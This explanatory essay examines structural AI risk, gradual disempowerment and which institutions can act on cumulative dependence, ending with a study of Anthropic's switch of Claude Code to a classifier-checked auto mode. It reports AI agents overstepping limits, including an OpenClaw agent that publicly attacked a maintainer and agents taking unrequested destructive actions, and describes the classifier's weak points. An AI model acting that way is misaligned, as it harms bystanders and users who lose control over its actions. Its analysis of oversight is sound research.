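# Who holds the levers on structural AI risk: developers, deployers, regulators, standard setters and courts

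## What structural AI risk is and what counts as a lever

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from the way many actors adopt and rely on artificial intelligence, rather than from a single faulty system or wrongdoer. Researchers in AI governance use the term for dangers that would remain even if engineers built every system well and the police caught every criminal. Because the harm builds up across many organisations, it is easiest to see in an example that involves only a few.

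A hypothetical region has forty hospitals. Each employs two senior doctors who read X-rays and scans, and three juniors who learn the work by making a first reading that a senior then corrects. A company offers software that makes the first reading faster, more cheaply and with fewer misses than a junior. Every hospital buys it for good reasons: patients wait less, money is short, and the seniors still check the output. The hospitals stop filling their junior posts, 120 in all. Over ten years the eighty seniors retire or move away, and no one has been trained to replace them. The software is still in use, and a new type of scanner or a change in the population may have made it less accurate, but no one left in the region has the training to tell.

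Most discussion of AI risk has sorted harm into misuse and accidents, and this case fits neither category. Misuse means that someone uses AI for a bad purpose, as in fraud with faked voices. An accident means that a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to one agent who could have prevented it by acting better. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations the risk stays about the same even if one agent changes course. In this case, if one of the forty hospitals had kept its juniors, the region would still have ended the decade with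 only a handful of readers to share among all of them.

The concept of structural AI risk covers how AI changes the situations people act in. If better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, for example, even a defensively minded government might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, though no AI system had failed. The concept also covers how situations shape AI. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

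The Uber case also shows how the word "structural" can mislead. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word suggests a problem in the structure, with no specific person or organisation in the wrong. That can lead people to believe that nobody could have decided otherwise. Blame may be hard to place, but the decisions are identifiable. Particular engineers disabled the brake, and in the hospital case forty managers each signed a contract.

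### Cumulative dependence and gradual disempowerment

Each hospital that automates adds to cumulative dependence, which is a society's total reliance on AI for work, decisions and skills, summed over all its organisations and users. The total can do damage that no single part of it does. If thirty hospitals automated and ten went on teaching, the region could perhaps still train enough readers. The serious loss comes when the last few hospitals automate, and their managers have no more reason to hesitate than the first ones had. The loss is also hard to reverse, since a hospital that wants juniors again needs seniors to teach them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) traces such losses to counting trained staff as a cost, when they are also the people who can understand, repair and govern a system.

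Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from a region to a civilisation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI takes over the work, the need for people fades, and with it much of the pressure to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can listen less to citizens whose taxes they do not need. Competition drives the change, because firms and governments that insist on human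 involvement lose ground to those that do not. Expectations speed it up, because people stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon have, as a medical student might avoid radiology, and the resulting shortage makes automation more necessary. One system cannot reliably correct another, since companies that profit from automation will also use their money to influence politics and culture. The result would be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, without any AI system having tried to seize power. They suggest tracking this with measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but their case rests on reasoning about incentives and on historical parallels.

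Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks people would probably notice gradual disempowerment and stop it. A slow process gives society time to understand it and to respond with the help of AI, so much of the work can wait until problems appear. The few states and companies that matter have only dozens of leaders, who have strong reasons to keep control. If AI systems do what their owners want, Davidson thinks the more likely bad outcome is that very few people hold power and everyone else loses out. He adds that handing decisions to AI may be an improvement where the AI serves people well. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the same doubt from sociology, arguing that the gradual scenarios include only the feedback that strengthens the trend. They leave out resistance and open conflict, so in them society slides towards catastrophe without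 meaningful opposition.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit replies that each proposed remedy relies on another institution. People expect the state to redistribute when wages fall, democratic values to restrain the state when it no longer needs its citizens' taxes, and economic or political measures to help if the culture drifts. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the declining need for people weakens all three systems at once. In a comment on Davidson's post, he added that formal power can stop being real power. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds, but the present king has neither power in practice. Another commenter replied that kings did not lose their powers quietly, citing the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James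 II. That history fits Jedlička's account of conflict rather better than Kulveit's.

Jedlička is surely right that people will resist. In the region of forty hospitals, there could be a scandal over missed cancers or a doctors' strike. But a protest in year nine would come after the teachers had gone, unless some institution had counted the trainees in year two and had the power to pay for more. Having years to respond helps only if someone can act during them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) grants that laws would protect people if they remained binding after people had lost their bargaining power. That protection would also depend entirely on whoever enforces the laws.

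### The institutions that a decision passes

Several parties make decisions that shape how scan-reading software affects a patient. The developer, the company that trains the AI model, chooses what the product can do and sets its defaults, the settings that apply unless an administrator or user changes them. By default, the software might issue reports by itself or hold each one until a doctor signs it. A cloud or app platform, the company whose servers or shop the product uses to reach its users, can admit it, restrict it or cut it off. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, is the hospital in this case, and it decides what to buy and which staff to keep. The overseer is the person who checks the output and can override it.

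Regulators, standards bodies and courts set the conditions under which developers and deployers work. A medical-device authority can refuse a product or attach terms to its approval. A standards body, an association in which experts agree on technical rules, defines an adequate check, and regulators and buyers often rely on its text. A court usually comes last, once someone has suffered harm and sued. This order is rough, since an authority may set its terms before anyone sells the product.

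Three other groups influence these institutions. Boards appoint and dismiss the managers of developers and deployers, and shareholders elect the boards. Public buyers, such as a health ministry that purchases for all forty hospitals, can require contract terms that no single hospital would ask for.

### Levers, authority and the four questions

A lever is a decision an institution can make that changes how much people hand over to AI, or on what terms. A rule that doctors must read one scan in twenty before they see the machine's answer is a lever, and so is a ministry's decision to fund sixty training posts. A hospital's published promise that "humans remain in charge" is not a lever if the staffing and software stay the same. Levers over dependence on AI tend to come late in the chain, as society adopts the technology. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic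 AI Risks* (2025) explains that gradual loss of control stems from capable AI, which people largely want, so most of the management has to happen at that stage.

An actor can hold a lever on paper without being able to use it. Formal authority is the right to decide, as written in law, contract or company rules. Real authority is control over what people actually do, and economists who study organisations have found that it often lies with whoever has the information or moves first. A hospital's chief of radiology may have the right to overrule scan-reading software, but if 400 scans arrive each day and two people are left to look at them, the sensitivity threshold the developer chose determines the result in nearly all cases. Dependence on such systems widens the gap between formal and real authority, because influence shrinks once "practical options for contesting or replacing systems disappear"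 (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

To judge whether an institution really holds a lever, one needs to know more than its powers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, split responsibility for a risk into capability (who can address it), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). Capability and obligation carry over directly to structural risk. Causal influence carries over badly, because no single hospital's failure to act produces the shortage. Two other things matter more there, namely whether an institution can see the total and whether it gains or loses by acting. That gives four questions:

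- Can it change the decision? The developer can, by shipping an update that hides the machine's reading until the doctor has recorded her own. A patients' association can only ask for one.
- Is it entitled or obliged to? A device regulator may have the right to refuse unsafe software and no say at all in how many trainees a hospital employs.
- Does it see the total effect? Each hospital knows its own rota. A ministry that collected staffing returns from all forty would see the supply of readers running down.
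- Has it a reason to act? The developer earns more as hospitals hand over more, and a hospital that goes on training juniors pays for readers whom its neighbours will hire.

A single hospital does well on the first two of these questions, because it can keep its juniors and nobody else has a better right to decide. It fails on the others, since it sees only one fortieth of the problem and would bear the whole burden of its own restraint. The ministry's position is nearly the reverse if it collects the figures but leaves hiring to the hospitals. When the answers are split between organisations like this, responsibility can spread so thinly that nobody has to answer for the result. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers the extreme case of an AI system that keeps operating with no identifiable owner, and finds no clear point at which a government could step in.

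The evidence that can answer the four questions differs from one institution to the next because their decisions leave different traces. A developer's default reaches all its users at once, so usage records can show its effect. A controlled experiment can measure whether a tired radiologist catches a machine's mistake, though the participants usually know that no patient depends on them. Deployers are numerous and don't disclose their reasons, so evidence about them has to come from surveys and field studies. Company filings and votes record what shareholders asked for and what boards conceded, but seldom the discussions that settled the matter. For regulators, standards bodies and courts, the texts establish formal authority, but an agency may never have the staff to use the powers a statute lists, and a ruling covers only the dispute that somebody chose to bring. Real authority is most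 visible in a conflict over access, or when a system goes wrong and someone has to switch it off.

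## Why the risk has no clear owner, in theory and in expert opinion

In the region with forty hospitals, every manager had the right to buy the software, and after ten years nobody could say who was responsible for the region losing its radiologists. Three older bodies of theory help to explain such outcomes. Political philosophers have studied how blame is diluted when many people contribute to one result. Economists who study organisations have asked why real authority often differs from formal authority. Other economists have long studied costs that fall on people who did not cause them. Each problem has its own remedy, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

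### Many hands

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed and could have known. The alternatives are to blame whoever is at the top, who may have known little about the policy, or to blame the whole department, which in practice means that nobody in it suffers.

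The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996. Programmers work in teams and build on other companies' code, so dozens of people may have contributed to a fault. She listed many hands as one of four barriers to holding anyone to account. The others were treating faults as bugs that nobody caused, the temptation to blame the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) quotes a machine-learning engineer who imagined AI developers copying an aircraft maker that blames its supplier: "I am just using someone else's component."

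If the problem is that many hands contribute to a harm, investigators should find a long list of small contributions, and the list should grow with the number of companies in the supply chain. The remedy is then to decide in advance who will be accountable, and to keep records. This account fits a single misread scan well, since the developer, the firm that installed the software, the hospital and the doctor who signed all contributed to the error. It fits the region's shortage less well. Thompson's officials all worked on one policy, whereas the forty hospitals made forty separate decisions, each dated and signed. An investigator with perfect records could list every decision and still find nobody who had done wrong.

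### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled the distinction between formal and real authority in 1997. In their model, a manager has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate can propose one. Either may fail to learn which project is good. If the manager learns, she picks her own project. If only the subordinate learns, the manager approves the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice would probably be worse. If *E* is the probability that the manager learns and *e* the probability that the subordinate does, the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although the manager always has the formal right to decide.

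Suppose that software takes the subordinate's place and has a usable answer in 95% of cases. A head of radiology who studies half the cases herself leaves 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, to the software. If staff cuts leave her time for only one case in ten, the figure rises to 85.5%, even though no contract or job description has changed. Aghion and Tirole also saw a benefit to the manager in seldom overruling a subordinate, who then works harder to find good projects, but this benefit has no obvious equivalent with software.

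Software also differs from a subordinate in that an outside company has already limited what it will propose. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, describes three levels of control. The developer sets the model's values in training, the organisation that buys access writes the instructions and designs the workflow, and its employees ask the questions. Buyers can adjust the second and third levels but not the first. Park calls the range of recommendations they can still reach the "behavioural feasible set".

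The size of that range depends on how far a model's answers can move from its usual ones. Suppose a model choosing between options A and B recommends B with probability *p* under neutral wording. A company with good reason to prefer A has to bring that probability below one half. This requires a shift of at least ½ ln(½ ÷ *p*) + ½ ln(½ ÷ (1 − *p*)), measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. That comes to about 0.51 for a model that recommends B nine times in ten, 1.61 at ninety-nine times in a hundred, and 2.76 at 999 in a thousand. If the developer's training allows a shift of at most 1, careful prompting might make the first model favor A, but it could not do so with the other two.

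To test whether such limits constrain models in practice, Park gave 20 business decisions, each with two options, to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, from before and after value training. The trained Llama was much less able than the untrained one to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it, and the commercial models were about as rigid as the trained Llama or more so. A separate ranking task showed that the training also changed which stakeholders Llama favoured. The evidence on the commercial models is indirect, since outsiders cannot test the versions from before value training. Some of the rigidity is deliberate, because limits that block harmful recommendations also rule out some legitimate ones.

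If the problem is a lack of real authority, new formal rights should change little compared with more time to study scans. But a manager who studied every case and overruled the software whenever she saw fit might still replace her trainees with it if other people bore most of the harm from the resulting shortage of trained staff.

### A hundred firms and a cost that they share

Economists call a cost external when it falls on people other than whoever causes it. Suppose each of a hundred firms could gain 10 units of money by automating some of its work. Each firm that automates also causes a cost of 15, perhaps because it stops training people whom the whole industry hires, and all hundred firms share that cost equally. The firm's own share is 0.15, so it gains 9.85 by automating, whatever the other firms do. All hundred therefore automate, and each gains 10 but bears a total cost of 15,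 which leaves it 5 worse off than if none had automated.

| Firms that have automated | Result for each of them | Result for each firm that has not | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.85 | −0.15 | −5 |
| 50 | +2.50 | −7.50 | −250 |
| 67 | −0.05 | −10.05 | −335 |
| 100 | −5.00 | n/a | −500 |

The middle rows would mislead anyone watching this industry from inside. When fifty firms have automated, they are comfortably ahead of where they started and the other fifty look badly run, although the industry as a whole has lost 250. The automated firms don't fall below where they started until the sixty-seventh firm automates, and even then any one of them that went back would lose a further 9.85.

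A charge of more than 9.85 on each firm that automates would stop this. At 9.90, a firm would be 0.05 worse off if it automated, so none of the hundred would automate or pay the charge, and each would stay at zero instead of falling to minus 5. Economists usually recommend a higher charge, equal to the harm done to others, which is 14.85 here, because firms differ. A firm that gained 12 from automating would still go ahead under a charge of 9.90, although it did 15 of damage. A charge of 14.85 would stop that firm but not one that gained 20, whose gain would exceed the damage.

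Victims will not recover the money themselves. Someone who loses 0.15 to each of a hundred firms has lost 15 in total, but if each claim costs 1 to bring, recovering the 15 costs 100. Where the victims are also automating firms, the claims cancel out, because each firm owes the others what they owe it. Tort law works best with one injurer and one substantial loss, so it is poorly suited to this problem. Private bargains are no easier. Ninety-nine firms could each pay the last one 0.10 to hold back. It would then get 9.90 instead of 9.85, and each payer would avoid a loss of 0.15, but every payer would do better still if only the others paid.

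An owner of 67 of the hundred firms would bear 10.05 of the cost of each automation and gain only 10, so it would hold back even without a charge. A health ministry that pays for every hospital in a region is in roughly that position, if the cost arrives while the same people still control the budget. A developer that sells to all hundred firms can see the total more easily than any of its customers, but it is not in that position, because it earns money on each sale and its customers bear the shortage. According to Saeri and colleagues, developers face a similar problem among themselves. One that slows down to make its models safer loses ground to its competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large.

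The example assumes a lot, above all that somebody knows the figure of 15. Automation also benefits people outside the firm that does it. If each automating firm gave its customers 6 in shorter waits and lower prices, the total effect would be 10 + 6 − 15, a gain of 1, and a charge of 9.90 would block something worthwhile. Disputes about whether cumulative dependence is harmful are partly disputes about these numbers, which nobody has measured. The arithmetic does show that clear responsibility is not enough. Even if every firm appointed a director who answers for automation, published its plans and admitted its share of the damage, every firm would still automate.

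### The causes together in one framework

Real cases mix these causes. Nguyen and colleagues, who study information systems at Munich and Kassel, reviewed 15 papers, re-analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, and identified three clusters of conditions, 20 in all, under which nobody can answer for what an AI system does. Structural causes lie in organisations and law, as when companies share responsibility along a supply chain or the rules are unclear. Technological causes lie in the system, which may be opaque, may act faster than any overseer, and cannot itself bear blame. Normative causes lie in what people believe and prefer, as when companies deflect blame through disclaimers, describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern, or put profit first.

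Nguyen and colleagues interpret the structural and technological clusters as accountability sinks. The term comes from Dan Davies's 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine* and describes arrangements that absorb blame so that no one has to answer for a decision, such as a dense bureaucracy or an unexplainable algorithm. Under the normative cluster, the sinks persist because some organisations profit from them. The clusters also reinforce one another. For example, commercial secrecy keeps systems opaque, and a long supply chain lets each company blame another. Making a model fully explainable would therefore remove only part of the problem.

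Twenty interview passages concerned practitioners who did not know that accountability standards for their work existed, or who had no contact with those standards. None of the 15 papers discussed this. The researchers had collected the interviews for a broader project, so the count is evidence that this happens but not of how common it is.

The researchers tested the conditions by turning them into 20 questions and applying them to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out long tasks on its own. After a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an OpenClaw agent, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him, and for more than a week nobody could identify who was running it. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions. The pursuit of profit was one of the three they did not find, because OpenClaw lacks the usual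 commercial pressures. Accountability can evidently fail without the competition that drives the hundred firms. But this is one case, and an extreme one, since the researchers describe OpenClaw as the most autonomous agent system on public record.

Nguyen and colleagues claim that some of these conditions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", but this holds only as long as the arrangement itself does not change. They accept that a clear allocation of duties would cure some conditions, and that new liability rules or sanctions could in principle cure most others. No reform can make an AI system feel punishment or remorse, but the law has worked around that limit before. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes how maritime courts can arrest a ship, which cannot feel remorse either, and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

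The 20 questions have a more serious limit for structural risk, because they cover only one deployment at a time. One question is whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for bad outcomes. All forty hospitals could truthfully answer yes, and the region could still run out of radiologists.

### What 272 experts think

Theory can explain why the risk has no clear owner, but finding out whom informed people would choose means asking them. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 of the experts completed, and published the results in June 2026. The 24 risks in the study, from privacy leaks to weapons, came from a catalogue that MIT researchers had compiled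 from 74 earlier lists. For each risk they claimed to know about, the experts rated the responsibility of seven types of actor on a five-point scale: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies, users, and people affected by AI who don't use it.

Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies received median ratings of 4 or 5 on most of the risks. People affected by AI, who were among the most vulnerable, mostly received 2 or 3. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, received comparatively low ratings. Some experts objected, and one argued that these companies control which models and checking tools their customers can get, a power that is easier to see in disputes over access than in ratings.

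The experts' written reasons are more revealing than the medians, because they show that some experts mean different things by "responsible" and could give different scores even if they agreed on every fact. One put developers first because they decide a model's design and default settings. Another rated governance bodies as minimally responsible for fraud, arguing that a judge holds criminals to account but is not responsible for their crimes. A third argued that makers of chatbots should not answer for call-centre workers whose employers replace them, just as makers of solar panels do not answer for the jobs of coal miners.

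Saeri and colleagues asked for one number, and they acknowledge that it does not distinguish between who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive. In the hospital case, an expert might give a 3 to the developer, which can act but has no duty to, and a 3 to the ministry, which may have the duty but no control over hiring. The identical ratings would hide the split between ability and duty that leaves the shortage without an owner. A high rating therefore records an expectation that someone will act, but it does not show whether that actor has a lever.

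Overreliance and unsafe use, the listed risk closest to cumulative dependence, ranked 8th when the experts chose their top three concerns and 20th by expected severity. Part of the gap arises because all the experts chose concerns, but only those who claimed knowledge of a risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

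The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm over five years, including deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure and breaches of privacy, but not the loss of skills or the inability to stop using a system. An expert who listed overreliance as a top concern described it as something that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which is hard to place on a scale whose top level starts at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars. The overreliance category also includes emotional attachment to chatbots and bad medical advice, but it leaves out the loss of human agency, the decline of employment and the devaluation of human effort, which are listed as separate risks. So neither ranking measures cumulative dependence itself.

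The answers also come mostly from people outside the two groups that would have to act. Of the experts who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. Most of the panel were from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The category of governance bodies combines legislators, regulators and standards bodies, although their powers are quite different. Company boards and public buyers had no categories of their own.

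### Shared responsibility as protection

On many risks, the experts gave moderate to high responsibility to deployers, users and infrastructure providers as well as to developers and governance bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that this can be a strength. Engineers call this kind of layered protection defence in depth. If a developer's tests, a regulator's approval and a doctor's check each miss one dangerous fault in ten, and their misses are independent, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on the same test images, they may miss the same faults, and the figure may be close to one in ten.

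Saeri and colleagues doubt that the two main layers of protection, developers and governance bodies, would fail independently. Competition tempts developers to cut back on precaution and to press governments for weaker rules, so the two groups that the experts hold most responsible could weaken at the same time. The experts rated competitive dynamics and governance failure as serious risks, with a 14 to 17% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changes. Saeri and colleagues conclude that primary responsibility should stay with developers and governance bodies, and that other actors should add protection without taking their place.

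Layers can also work against a cost that no single body can control. In the example of the hundred firms, no institution needs to impose the whole charge of 9.85. A regulator's licence fee of 4, an insurance premium of 3 and a public buyer's staffing requirement that costs 3 would add up to 10, and all hundred firms would hold back from automating. If the insurer then cut its premium to 2.50 to win customers, the total would fall to 9.50 and all hundred would automate, although the regulator and the public buyer had changed nothing.

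## What usage records show about developers' default settings

A developer can add or remove a layer of protection for all its customers at once by changing a default. Usage records, the logs companies keep of what people do with a product, can show how many users had already moved away from a default before the company changed it. The best-documented case is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the programmer's approval of each action with an automated check and published the figures behind its decision.

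### Who sets how much an agent may do

How much an agent does without asking depends on the model's training, the product's default, the administrator's settings and the user's choices. Training gives the model habits, such as stopping to ask when a request is unclear, and developers publish rules that describe the habits they want. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both put the developer's rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the user. A business can therefore restrict its users or give them more freedom only within limits the developer sets.

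These documents work much like public policy because they affect everyone who uses the model, but the developer can rewrite them on its own authority. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to encourage reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection, while accepting that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. That test applies to one person at a time, so it would not detect a shortage like the one in the hospital region.

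An agent's default level of autonomy is a design choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to act without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can set it independently of the agent's capabilities. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple agent has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background.

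Administrators and users then choose within what the developer offers. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code session started in a terminal uses the mode named in the user's command, or else the mode set in a settings file, or else the built-in default. An administrator's settings file overrides a user's. Users can switch out of a starting mode that an administrator has chosen, but they cannot enter the automated mode if the administrator has disabled it. Since 31 October 2026, settings that a company's administrator sends through Anthropic's servers have taken effect without the user being asked, according to Anthropic's changelog (Anthropic, 2026).

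Anthropic keeps some decisions for itself. It can switch the automated mode off from its own servers, and new sessions then start with manual approval. It has also fixed the number of blocked actions after which the automated check returns control to the user, at three in a row or twenty in a session. For some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, the check blocks the action even when the user has agreed, and the user has to leave the automated mode to go ahead. The default rules also block the agent from merging code that no person has approved and from starting another agent that runs without human approval. A company's engineers can still adjust many of these rules.

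### What Anthropic recorded before the change

For most of its history, Claude Code asked users to approve every file change and command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of exchanges in Claude Code and in products that other companies built on Claude. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, in which the user approves nothing by hand. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

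The increase could mean that people learn to trust the agent, which is mostly how Anthropic interprets it, or that cautious people leave. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Following the same people over time would distinguish between these explanations, but the published curve compares people at different levels of experience.

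The study also measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that better models could not be the only cause. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to ordinary work.

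Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users who interrupt for these reasons are steering the work, but this does not show that they would notice a dangerous command.

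The model itself provided much of the oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic recommended that developers train models to stop and ask in this way. It also described a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Some users may have kept this gap on purpose as a margin of safety, although the term implies that it is unused capacity.

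### The switch of August 2026

Anthropic first offered auto mode, an alternative to Claude Code's default setting, in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the default as "purposefully conservative". Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that the preview was for business teams and that each team needed its administrator's approval. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and blocks the action if it appears destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. The classifier does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision.

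On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode a week later. Its main argument was that users had come to approve permission prompts by reflex. They accepted 97% of prompts. In addition, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

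To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The classifier then judged the same commands. Anthropic reported how often each caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining figures were calculated by subtraction.

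| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the more than a thousand dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. If every command had needed approval from both, 110 would still have got through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone, because the testers caught only six that the classifier missed. Testers also got worse as they saw more prompts, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

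Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

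Auto mode remained opt-in for Enterprise customers and for anyone who used Claude Code through Anthropic's programming interface or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to give administrators time to review the change. Individual subscribers had a week between the announcement and the switch, though those who had already pinned a different default kept it. By November the opt-in had ended, and according to Anthropic's documentation, current versions started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan and platform, except for organisations with a special configuration for American health-privacy law.

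The new default has also moved beyond programming. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. In November it changed a setup tool for customers building their own agents, so that new agents also let a model judge risky actions by default.

### How much the company's evidence can bear

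Anthropic measured its own product, designed the test and chose what to publish. The testers were paid to finish a session in an artificial environment where nothing of theirs was at risk, so they may have read prompts less carefully than a programmer about to lose a month of her own work. Independent experiments on human overseers are a better guide to how large that difference is. The 97% approval rate doesn't show how carefully people read prompts, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too.

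An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, supports this doubt. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than its user wanted, most of them harder to judge than a plainly dangerous command. The classifier let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to nearly one in three. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand. The August test compared the classifier with typical reviewers, so it provides little evidence about careful ones.

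The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. Different flagging rates could also distort the result. For example, the safety systems might have flagged one in a hundred manual sessions but one in twenty auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode attracts longer and riskier tasks. The share of all sessions with serious unrequested harm would then be 0.063% with manual approval and 0.12% in auto mode, the reverse of the ranking among flagged sessions. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates differed this much, but the announcement does not include them.

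Auto mode also has an effect that the August figures left out. According to Anthropic's documentation, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. In February the company had called these stops an important kind of oversight. The switch therefore removed routine prompts and made Claude less likely to check with the user, but only the loss of the prompts has been studied in a published comparison.

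Anthropic counted dangerous commands, harmful sessions and successful attacks. These all happen within one session, so they do not measure cumulative dependence. Anthropic also reported that team and enterprise users of auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes for review, which it presented as a gain in productivity. If a team has the same number of reviewers, each has about a quarter more to read. Any decline in how carefully they read, or in how well junior programmers learn to find faults that an agent has introduced, would only show up over months or years, and the classifier could stop every dangerous command without preventing it.

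The October extension goes further beyond the evidence, since Anthropic notes that the published data apply only to Claude Code. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can undo an edit, but people who use a general-purpose app to send messages or manage a calendar often cannot undo its actions.

### Other developers' defaults

OpenAI and Google started with defaults similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI released its command-line agent Codex in April 2025, and by default it asked before editing a file or running a command. Google's Gemini CLI followed two months later with similar prompts and a setting named "yolo" that let users skip them. By the summer of 2026 Codex also had an Auto-review mode, in which an automated reviewer takes over approvals, and a Full Access mode without that review.

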